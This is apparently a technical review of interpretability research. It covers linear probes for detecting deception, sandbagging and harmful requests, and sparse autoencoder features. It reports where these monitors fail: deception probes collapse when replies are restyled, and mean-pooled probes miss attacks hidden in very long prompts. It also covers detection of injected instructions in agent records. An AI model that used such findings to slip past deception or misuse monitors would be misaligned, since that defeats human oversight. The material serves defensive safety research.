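Varying the style of the model's replies is an easy way to widen a training set. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* with the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data were answers to 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other for false ones. A probe on the last token of the reply separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

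Kumar then asked the models to reply in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a child or a robot. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485, about the same as guessing. After adding four of the styles to the training data, Kumar tested the new probe on the other four: Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. It scored 0.983 on these unseen styles in the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model.

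Much of this recovery in the larger model didn't come from the added styles. Kumar chose a new layer for the second experiment, and the original kind of probe also did far better there:

| Training data, 27-billion model | Layer | Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

At the same layer, the added styles raised the average by only 0.062, and most of that gain came from sarcasm and Shakespearean English. The styled data may have helped indirectly, since Kumar picked the layer while training the new probe. Even so, the result doesn't support Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data alone caused the collapse in the largest model, because choosing a layer using only plain answers lowered the average at least as much.

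Another problem is that the probe probably detects the instruction to lie, not the lie itself. In 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction, and the probe separated these from honest answers as well as it separated actual lies. Adding pirate and robot styles can't correct this, because the same instruction accompanies the deceptive examples in every style. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) cites other evidence that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions pick up spurious correlations.

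Jayabahu gives a formula for how closely the two labels agree. If d₀ is the rate of lying under the honest instruction and d₁ the rate under the deceptive one, "told to lie" and "lied" agree in a share

γ = ½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

of cases, when half the cases carry each instruction. With d₀ = 0 and d₁ = 0.65, γ is 0.825. The other 17.5 percent of cases are the ones that could tell a researcher which label the probe follows. When a model obeys both instructions perfectly, γ is 1 and no such cases exist.

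Kumar also varied the number of dimensions available to a probe by reducing the activations to their top k principal components. With one component, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. It reached at least 0.91 with five components and 0.99 with 50. Kumar concludes from this that deception doesn't have a single direction. But a logistic probe on 50 components still combines them into one direction, so the result shows only that this direction isn't the one along which activations vary most.

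Results on transfer between datasets are better evidence against a universal direction. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs. Kumar tested the multi-dimensional probes only on data like their training data and the style-trained probes only on new styles, so neither experiment shows whether either fix would work across kinds of deception.

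### Limiting the directions a probe can use

A probe with thousands of weights can exploit any quirk of its training set. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, give it only a few numbers, derived from how the model plays different characters. For deception, they used eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and the default assistant. Each answered the same ten questions under two versions of its instructions. The procedure has four steps:

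1. Average the activations over each persona's replies to get one vector per persona.
2. Subtract the mean of all the persona vectors from each.
3. Find the three principal components u₁, u₂ and u₃ along which the results vary most.
4. Replace every activation z in the training data with the three numbers u₁·z, u₂·z and u₃·z, and train an ordinary logistic probe on them.

The first component cleanly separated deceptive from honest personas, although the method for finding it doesn't use these labels. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on others, using five datasets for deception and five for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In Llama 3.2-3B, persona coordinates improved most transfers between datasets, especially where the ordinary probe had done badly. Some results got worse, mainly when the training and test data came from the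 same dataset, probably because persona coordinates discard most of the activation.

Components built from deceptive and sycophantic personas together also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours. This improvement suggests that the datasets share something the ordinary probes missed. The evidence is still thin, because most of the sycophancy test sets had 40 examples, one had only 22, and the main results come from a single small model. The researchers also tried several families of personas, so some of the gain may come from a lucky choice among them.

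Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, choose among directions in the training data. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie, then tested them in three other situations. In two of these, the model was a trader who might hide the use of inside information, first in a report and then when asked directly. In the third, it performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

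They reduced the training activations to 100 principal components and used a greedy search to find a subset that would transfer to the new situation. The search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the new situation, stopping after 8 to 15. They trained the probe's weights on role-play alone, but the search used labels from the new situation, so its results show what is possible without providing a usable fix.

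In the usable version, a language model judged each component. Yoo and Skapars gave it the eight role-play examples that scored highest on the component and the eight that scored lowest, and had it describe the contrast and rate how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice.

| Components available to the probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
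|---|---|---|
| All activation dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Greedy search, with labels from the new situation | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the trading report, the judge's choice of contexts closed 78 percent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search, compared with 25 percent for sandbagging. The direct question about trading was uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.

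These results fit the explanation of Holstege and colleagues. Nearly all the components that the ordinary probe relied on most were among the 30 with the largest variance. Many of those that the greedy search chose for the trading report ranked much lower in variance, including numbers 62, 66, 89 and 93. A probe with the 19 highest-variance components also did much worse than one with the judge's 19. Component 62, which the judge rated highly, contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, a difference that makes sense in a trading firm as well as in a role-play.

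Like any description based on top examples from one dataset, the judge's descriptions may not hold on other data. A component that separates denials from details in role-play may separate something else in a sandbagging test, which could be one reason for the small gain there. The study covers one model and one source of training data.

### Very long inputs

A probe can fail on long inputs even if its direction remains correct. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts. They also tested the probes on long prompts, where the request came before, after or within computer code. Similar prompts with harmless requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

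The simplest probe scores each token and takes the mean:

f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the mean is 1.5, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens the same request gives a mean of about −0.998.

An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted mean and learns how much weight to give each token. But a million small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe, which takes a weighted mean within each window of ten tokens and outputs the highest, so harmless code elsewhere can't lower the result. Another design, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds up those scores.

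| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
| MultiMax with 20 directions | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% |

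The first two rows are the most informative about faithfulness. Both probes learn w by training on the mean, but the second computes a moving average along the text, in which each new token counts for half, and reports its highest value. It missed 1.73 percent of long attacks, compared with 99.13 percent for the first probe. The token-level direction w therefore still picked out harmful requests in very long prompts, and most of the first probe's failure came from taking the mean.

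Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, since a longer text has more harmless tokens that might score high. MultiMax with 20 directions missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts. The researchers set the alarm threshold on short prompts, so all these figures mix ranking errors with calibration errors.

Training directly on long prompts worked about as well as the rolling design but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The rolling attention probe achieved its result with no long prompts in its training data. The training data did include multi-turn attacks, which start harmlessly and become malicious over several messages, but the probe still missed about a quarter of the new ones.

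### Conversations that reveal information gradually

The concept itself may behave differently in a multi-turn conversation than in a single prompt. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) studied probes for whether a question can be answered from the information given. They trained the probes on single questions, such as maths problems with a missing quantity, and applied them unchanged to 423 conversations in which the user revealed one requirement per turn. In these conversations, a probe's score should change at the turn when the model has enough information to solve the task.

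In three of the four models, the frozen probes had AUROCs of only 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had been strongest on single questions. In most conversations, they indicated one or two turns too early that the information was complete. The direction that separated complete from incomplete conversations was 57 to 81 degrees from the directions found in single questions. The model's own earlier replies contributed to this. Removing them raised the frozen probe's best result in one model, Granite, from 0.789 to 0.829.

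Probes trained on the conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, but changing the training contexts introduced a new alias, a turn's relative position in the conversation. Later turns are more likely to be complete, and relative position alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.934. The researchers had tried to weaken this link by making 21 percent of the conversations complete early. When they compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, while a classifier that just counted the words in the user's messages scored 0.79. The information is present in the activations, but these results don't show that the probes detect anything beyond the wording.

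### How unfamiliar the test contexts were

The repairs had to cope with different degrees of novelty:

| Repair | Kind of context missing from training | Labels from that context used |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed ally and rival trials | Two new templates for inferring the bit | No |
| Four added styles | Four other styles | No |
| Persona coordinates | Other deception and sycophancy datasets | No |
| Greedy choice of components | Insider trading and sandbagging | Yes |
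| Judge's choice of components | Insider trading and sandbagging | No |
| Rolling attention | Very long prompts | No |
| Multi-dimensional probes | None | |
| Retraining on conversations | None | |

None of these tests used an unseen kind of context to distinguish the target concept from its closest alternative. Jayabahu's new templates come nearest, but the training data already contained rival trials from other templates. A harder test would be to train a probe on the ally and rival game, then apply it without retraining to a model that gives false answers for a different reason, such as playing a character who is sincerely mistaken. The prescribed answer would again differ from the truth, but there would be no rival to signal the difference.

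## Sparse autoencoder features in running text

Unlike the probes in the previous sections, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so what counts as a feature depends on the training method. Most methods treat each token as a separate example, even though its activation depends on the text before it.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Let h be the activation at one token. The SAE processes it in three steps:

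1. The encoder computes one number for every feature by multiplying h by a matrix of weights and adding an offset.
2. A function σ sets most of these numbers to 0. One common choice, ReLU, removes the negative ones, and another, TopK, keeps only the k largest. The result is the sparse code z, which lists the strength of each feature.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to approximate h.

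In symbols,

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss as small as possible on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) is usually the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. TopK SAEs limit the number of active features directly, so they don't need the second term.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reproduce h exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 5 on the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for using two features and 0.5 for using one, so training favours the single combined feature.

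Several of the SAEs in this section represent each 2,304-number activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using a dictionary of 16,384 features. About 20 of these features are active on an average token.

### Each token on its own

Minimising a squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable code under Bayes' rule. The penalty plays the part of a prior, an assumption about which codes are likely before anyone looks at the activation. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, used this equivalence to work out what SAE training assumes about language. The penalties for T tokens simply add up, so the prior is a product:

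P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Each factor contains the code of only one token, so the codes are independent under this prior. A harbour feature is no more likely to be active at token 100 if it was active at token 99. The factors also have the same form, so the number of active features should follow the same distribution at the start of a text as 500 tokens later. Shuffling the tokens would not change such a loss, and researchers often shuffle them.

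Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with the activations of two language models. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways activations at that position vary across texts. It rose steadily with position in the models, but hardly changed in an artificial signal with the same statistics at every position. Later activations therefore seem to require more features to describe.

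They also approximated each activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones, which explained up to 80 percent of its variance with 500 tokens of context. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions would capture about 22 percent of an evenly spread vector with 2,304 entries. But the activations were clearly more structured over time than the artificial signal.

An SAE can produce accurate codes even if its prior wrongly treats them as independent across tokens. Attention has already brought earlier information into the activation, so the SAE can find a topic feature there without using earlier codes. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tested how much reconstruction improves when each feature's strength at the previous token contributes to it. Error fell by at most 0.89 percent in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and by about 0.4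 percent in Gemma-2-2B. More flexible corrections might reduce it further, but the independence assumption seems to add little reconstruction error.

Context can also distort which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) selects. Suppose a TopK SAE can use two features per token. Early in a text about a harbour, "boats" has a strength of 3 and "timetables" a strength of 2, so both are active. Later the text also describes a quarrel, and "quarrel" has a strength of 2.5. "Timetables" still has a strength of 2, but it is now third and drops out of the code. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the network no longer represents the timetable. BatchTopK, a common variant, reduces this problem by sharing one budget among all the tokens in a training batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

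### Similar activations with different features

Lubana and colleagues prove a related result for SAEs that can use at most K features at once. Suppose activations near some point can vary in m independent ways, and K is no larger than m. If the SAE reconstructs these activations accurately, it must use different sets of features for some activations that lie very close together.

They illustrate this with a conversation in which someone goes through the days of the past week. If the activations for the days lie on a ring of radius 1, an SAE that can use only one feature at a time needs many directions to cover the ring, for example one every 10 degrees. Every point is then within 5 degrees of some feature, so the squared error is less than 1 percent of the activation's squared length.

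An activation at 4 degrees uses the feature at 0 degrees, and one at 6 degrees uses the feature at 10 degrees. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but they share no active feature. An analyst would find 36 narrow features, each with a plausible description, and could easily miss the ring. If two features could be active at once, four features spaced 90 degrees apart would reproduce the ring exactly, and their strengths would change gradually along it.

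The result guarantees that such pairs exist when the budget is too small, but it doesn't show how common they are in a real SAE with a budget of 20 or more.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with several specific ones, such as algebra and geometry in place of mathematics. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those that start with an uppercase "L". An analyst who finds both can combine them, so this kind of splitting does little harm.

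Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S" and is active on most tokens that do. It is inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to forms of that word, is active. Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times what feature 6510 typically reaches, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

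To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the word's first letter and removed feature 1085. The model's preference for S fell far more than when they removed any other feature. After they took the S component out of feature 1085's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represented and used the fact that "short" starts with S even though the feature that seemed to mean this was inactive.

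This happens because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one combined feature than for two separate ones. Suppose s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate features would each have a strength of 1 on this word, so the penalty would be 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit of strength. A single feature along s + w, scaled to length 1, needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct s + w exactly. The combined feature never wrongly implies "starts with S", because "short" always does, and the general feature remains available for other words.

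An experiment with artificial data confirmed this explanation. An SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly replaces it. They studied first letters because the correct labels are certain. Applying the result to topics or intentions is an extrapolation, but the cause of absorption, a specific concept that always occurs with a general one, is very common.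 For example, a feature for deception might be inactive in exactly the texts where a feature for insider trading is active.

A feature is usually described by a list of its top examples, which won't reveal such gaps because it contains only tokens on which the feature is active.

### The cost of one meaning per feature

Absorption is one case of a more general conflict. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe an SAE by three numbers. The rate R is the average number of active features, and the distortion D is the average squared error. For polysemanticity, they compare each of the m features with every true concept and take the highest squared cosine similarity:

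P = average over features of (1 − highest squared cosine similarity with any concept)

P is 0 if every feature points along a single concept. Stricter limits on P provably never improve the best achievable combination of rate (R) and distortion (D), though in some cases they don't worsen it either. Under simplifying assumptions, if each of an SAE's features stands for one concept, R + D exactly equals the average number of concepts present.

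Suppose "ferry" and "timetable" are perpendicular concepts that always occur together, on 10 percent of tokens. The average number of concepts per token is then 0.2.

| Features in the dictionary | R | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each concept | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One for "ferry" only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One for both together | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The combined feature has the best rate and distortion, and the description "ferry timetables" fits all the training data. In a text about trains, however, "timetable" occurs without "ferry", so the combined feature is active at about 0.71 and the reconstruction misses half of the activation's squared length. The description is faithful only where the two concepts occur together.

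Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity depends on which concepts occur together in the training data, and that new SAE designs must account for this. Their exact rule assumes that concepts are perpendicular and either fully present or absent, which may not hold for real activations. They also derived conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity should meet, and tested existing measures on public SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly passed, and one based on descriptions by a language model did worse than far simpler ones. Comparisons between SAE designs often rely on scores of that kind.

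### Predicting part of the activation from context

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention step compares the current activation with earlier ones and builds the predictable part from a weighted average of their codes. An ordinary sparse code then describes the novel part, which is what remains. Only this part has a sparsity limit, so the independence assumption applies only to it.

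On Gemma-2-2B, its reconstruction was about as good as that of ordinary SAEs. The normalised error was 0.139 on stories, 0.139 on web text and 0.152 on code, compared with 0.152, 0.139 and 0.149 for the best SAE. The predictable codes, however, captured structure that the ordinary codes missed:

- In 50 short stories with clear event boundaries, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes grouped tokens mainly by word, for example putting occurrences of "and" together.
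- In garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, clusters of predictable codes matched the correct reading. Clusters of ordinary codes matched the misleading one.
- In the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats, predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly within each turn.

Some of this follows from the design, because a weighted average of earlier codes changes slowly whatever the text is about, and two tokens in the same event are usually close together. The quantitative garden-path test is also indirect. The similarity between subject and verb hardly changed when the researchers replaced "old" with "sailors", which removes the ambiguity. They take this as evidence that the codes retain both readings, but a code that barely distinguishes neighbouring words would give the same result.

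Another test is more convincing because it gives familiar words new relations. The researchers assigned words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a graph, then showed the model a 500-step walk along the links. The model could have learned the graph's layout only from this walk. The predictable codes reproduced the layout clearly, and the other codes did so partially. When the researchers replaced the final word's representation with that of another point, the model's predictions changed as the graph implied for four of nine points.

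The main drawback is that the predictable part isn't sparse. When Luo and colleagues trained the method on Gemma-2-2B, its full code had an average of about 3,700 active entries per token, too many to inspect one by one. The method also added about 1.07 billion parameters and explained only 62 percent of the variance, compared with 73 percent for an ordinary SAE. Lubana and colleagues, however, found that the two reconstructed equally well. The discrepancy may be partly because Luo and colleagues trained on half as many tokens.

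The method is also sensitive to the choice of layer. In deep layers of a Llama model, the novel part often came to dominate during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest ordinary SAEs may suit such layers better, because the network discards context it no longer needs to predict the next word there.

### Encouraging features to persist

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a sparse code for each token but reserve 20 percent of the features for high-level content. Let u_t be the part of the code that contains these features. For each token, an extra loss term compares u_t with the code of the previous token and with codes v from other passages:

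−log [ exp(cos(u_t, u_{t−1})) / Σ exp(cos(u_t, v)) ]

The sum includes u_{t−1} itself. The loss is low when u_t resembles the previous token's code more than it resembles the other codes in the sum. Without the other passages, the SAE could keep the loss low by giving every token the same high-level code.

Probes on these SAEs identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, better than probes on ordinary SAEs, and lost little accuracy on parts of speech. On Gemma-2-2B, the new SAE explained 75 percent of the variance and the ordinary ones 75 to 76 percent, and all had a description score of 0.83. The choice of which tokens to compare favours some kinds of information over others. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, a probe on Pythia-160M improved by 0.11 at identifying the question but lost 0.10 on parts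 of speech.

In a text made of four unrelated passages, most of the strongest features changed at the boundaries, but some remained active in later passages on other subjects. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains earlier context. If so, a feature described as "biology" may be active because biology came up earlier, and a reader could wrongly conclude from the description that the current sentence is about biology.

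The division into high-level and low-level features doesn't always appear. In Bhalla and colleagues' SAE for Pythia-160M, the high-level features changed less from token to token than the low-level ones, with scores of 0.09 and 0.17. When Luo and colleagues trained the same design, the high-level features changed more, with scores of 0.18 and 0.11.

Luo and colleagues' own design lets each feature learn how long to persist. An ordinary sparse code gives feature j a strength z_j(t) at token t, and the SAE then updates a running state:

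s_j(t) = ρ_j·s_j(t − 1) + (1 − ρ_j)·z_j(t)

The decoder takes the states as input instead of the strengths. If a feature has a strength of 10 at one token and 0 afterwards, a coefficient ρ of 0.1 gives states of 9, 0.9 and 0.09 at that token and the next two. With a coefficient of 0.9, the states are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Training sets a coefficient for each feature, and most stay small, with a median of about 0.13 in Pythia-160M.

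This Persistent SAE explained 73 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, as much as an ordinary SAE. On text that switched between exam subjects, a probe that read only the slowest 1 percent of its features had an AUROC of 0.80 for the current subject, compared with 0.56 for a random 1 percent. When the researchers instead averaged an ordinary SAE's features with a fixed coefficient of 0.9, a probe that read every feature had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. But the averaged features explained at most 33 percent of the variance. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates subject information in a few features without losing reconstruction quality.

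The states are less sparse than the codes, with about 560 active entries per token in Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions also predicted activity less well for slow features (0.79) than for fast ones (0.89).

Luo and colleagues also studied records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained malicious instructions hidden in a document or message. The slow features still distinguished these records up to 350 tokens after the instructions, when the fast features were close to chance. The running state alone probably can't explain this. The slowest feature among the published Gemma examples has a coefficient of 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens and is practically zero after 350. Unless other features are much slower, the slow features must have become active again in the later text, which the researchers also consider likely.

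### One code for a whole passage

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. Its Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. Cross-Chunk should favour information that the two passages share, such as their subject, over the exact wording of either.

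They trained these SAEs and two token-level ones on the same billion tokens, using a model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters:

| Test | Best token-level SAE | Best reported chunk-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a stable high-level meaning | 17.2% | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Related passage among the top five results | 64.1% | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Backtracking recognised without cue words | Under 5% | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |

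The retrieval test used pairs of passages with few words in common. In the backtracking test, passages described someone abandoning one plan for another, and the researchers removed words such as "wait" that often signal this. They also tested passages that contained the cue words but no backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance".

The 66 percent figure is for one kind of reasoning. One score averages how well a method recognises reasoning without cue words and how well it rejects cue words alone. On this score, an ordinary SAE reached 46.6 percent and three versions of Joint-Chunk reached 59 to 64 percent. A Temporal SAE was best at recognising reasoning in the original passages, which still contained the cue words.

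A code averaged over a 512-token chunk can't show which token a feature responds to, and it may lose a concept mentioned only once. Probes that averaged over long prompts missed harmful requests for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also ran each passage through the model without the text that came before it, so their results don't show whether features keep their meaning when that text changes.

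### Whether a feature keeps its meaning

None of these methods has been shown to give each feature one meaning across contexts. Most of the evidence concerns how well codes fit a sequence, and a feature can fit every sequence well while meaning different things in different ones. For example, a feature's activity could be smooth throughout a document on cosmology and another on labour law, even though the feature means something different in each.

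| Measurement | What it compares | Would it expose this feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | An activation and its approximation | No |
| Smoothness | Neighbouring tokens | No |
| Persistence in chunk-level SAEs | Adjacent passages, against passages from different documents | No |
| Subject probes | Many features at once | Not reliably |
| Description scores | Texts where the feature is active or inactive | Possibly |

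A feature counted as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept, so as many as four could be about something else.

The backtracking test comes closest to what is needed. Wang and colleagues chose one feature for each kind of reasoning and fixed its cut-off before testing it on rewritten passages. This is evidence that a few selected features keep their meaning when the wording changes, although the backtracking feature missed a third of the cases. Feature sensitivity scores apply a similar idea to many more features. A harder test would try the same features on conversations like those where truth readings reversed.

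A single feature may be the wrong unit for describing broad subjects. Luo and colleagues identified features that tended to be active near each other, then followed them into a new document. A feature's partners distinguished a continued subject from a changed one more strongly than the feature itself did. Information about the subject was therefore spread over groups of features, so a description of any one feature would be incomplete.

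Encouraging features to persist across tokens doesn't necessarily prevent absorption either. If a general mathematics feature is inactive on one word in a proof, a loss that compares neighbouring tokens will penalize the gap. But if a whole chapter is about algebra, an algebra feature can replace the mathematics feature throughout, and the loss won't penalize this because both features stay consistent from token to token.

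## Written descriptions of features

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have numbers but no names. Some SAEs have more than a million features, too many for people to examine one by one, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Many of these descriptions appear on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Researchers can test a description on new text.

### The automated pipeline

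In 2023, researchers used a language model to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, note that the same steps have since become standard for SAE features:

1. Search a large collection of texts for passages in which the feature is active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the explainer, with the active tokens marked. It writes a short description of what they have in common.
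3. Give another language model, the simulator, this description and some new passages without marks. It predicts the feature's strength on each token, for example from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. This is the simulation score, and a perfect description would score 1.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five kinds of score that need less. Two common alternatives to simulation are detection and fuzzing, as defined in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026). In detection, a judge reads the description and decides which new passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the passages contain marked tokens, and the judge decides which marks are correct. EleutherAI,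 a research organisation, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A low score can mean that the description is poor or that the feature has no simple meaning to describe, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that these tests do not separate the two. High scores can also mislead, because they depend on which passages the researchers used for the test.

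### Errors that a high score can hide

Precision and recall measure different ways a description can be wrong. Precision is how often the feature is active in passages that fit the description. Recall is how often the description fits passages in which the feature is active.

Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, made up of all 60 passages about ferries and all 40 about chess. Another 240 passages are about other boats.

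| Description | Passages that fit | Feature active in | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 300 | 60 | 20% | 60% |
| Ferry timetables | 15 | 15 | 100% | 15% |
| Ferries | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| Ferries or chess | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

"Boats" is too broad and "ferry timetables" is too narrow. "Ferries" is correct as far as it goes but omits an unrelated meaning.

A typical test would make the description "boats" look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher tests it on 50 passages where the feature is active and 50 random passages where it is inactive. About 30 of the active passages concern ferries and fit the description. Of the inactive passages, 2.4 percent are about other boats, so on average 1.2 of the 50 fit. The measured precision is 96 percent (30/31.2), but the true precision is 20 percent. If the ferry passages activate the feature more strongly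 than the chess passages, and the researcher tests only the strongest 50, recall will appear to be 100 percent.

A better test would include inactive passages that closely resemble the active ones. If all 50 inactive passages were about other boats, precision would fall to 30/80, or 38 percent. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses similarity to find such passages and reports that the harder test exposes biases in existing methods. The paper also divides each description into components and revises it repeatedly with a tree-based procedure. Both changes improved the descriptions, which in earlier work had tended to be too broad and to ignore a feature's multiple meanings.

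Close negatives, such as passages about sailing boats, would show that "boats" is too broad, but they wouldn't help researchers find the chess passages. To find a missing meaning, researchers need passages that activate the feature but don't fit the description.

Precision also matters for more abstract claims. Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, 2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted tokens into other text and had a language model write counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that sparse autoencoders can favour simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning.

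### Coffee features in and out of context

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, compared descriptions with behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, and descriptions written by OpenAI's o4-mini model. One feature, "mentions of coffee and related terms", largely deserved its description. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and even when "coffee" stood among meaningless strings of letters. Others did not behave as described:

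| Description (shortened) | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Also active on "coffin" |
| Morocco and related concepts | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also active on a camera's exposure |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Active on "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| Coffee's origins, effects and cultural significance | Active on "Africa" near "coffee", but not near "zebras" |

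The first two features seem to respond to the letters "coff" and "mor", not to a concept. Their descriptions have low recall because they omit other words with the same letters. The drinks feature both misses some text that fits its description and responds to some that doesn't. It appears to detect the position after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank". The last feature also depends on context, but in a way a reader would expect from its description.

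The wording of these descriptions doesn't show how much context a feature needs. A reader can't tell that "mentions of coffee" works for an isolated word and "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" does not.

Descriptions were also poor at telling similar features apart. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee. For each of the five descriptions, Ronge and colleagues chose ten fitting terms, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and added up each feature's rescaled activations on them. The matching feature had the highest total for only two of the five sets. On the terms for wine and coffee, the matching feature totaled 0.48, while the feature described as "coffee-related experiences" totaled 3.38. The test itself may explain part of this failure, because short terms leave out the context that the wine and coffee feature needs to activate.

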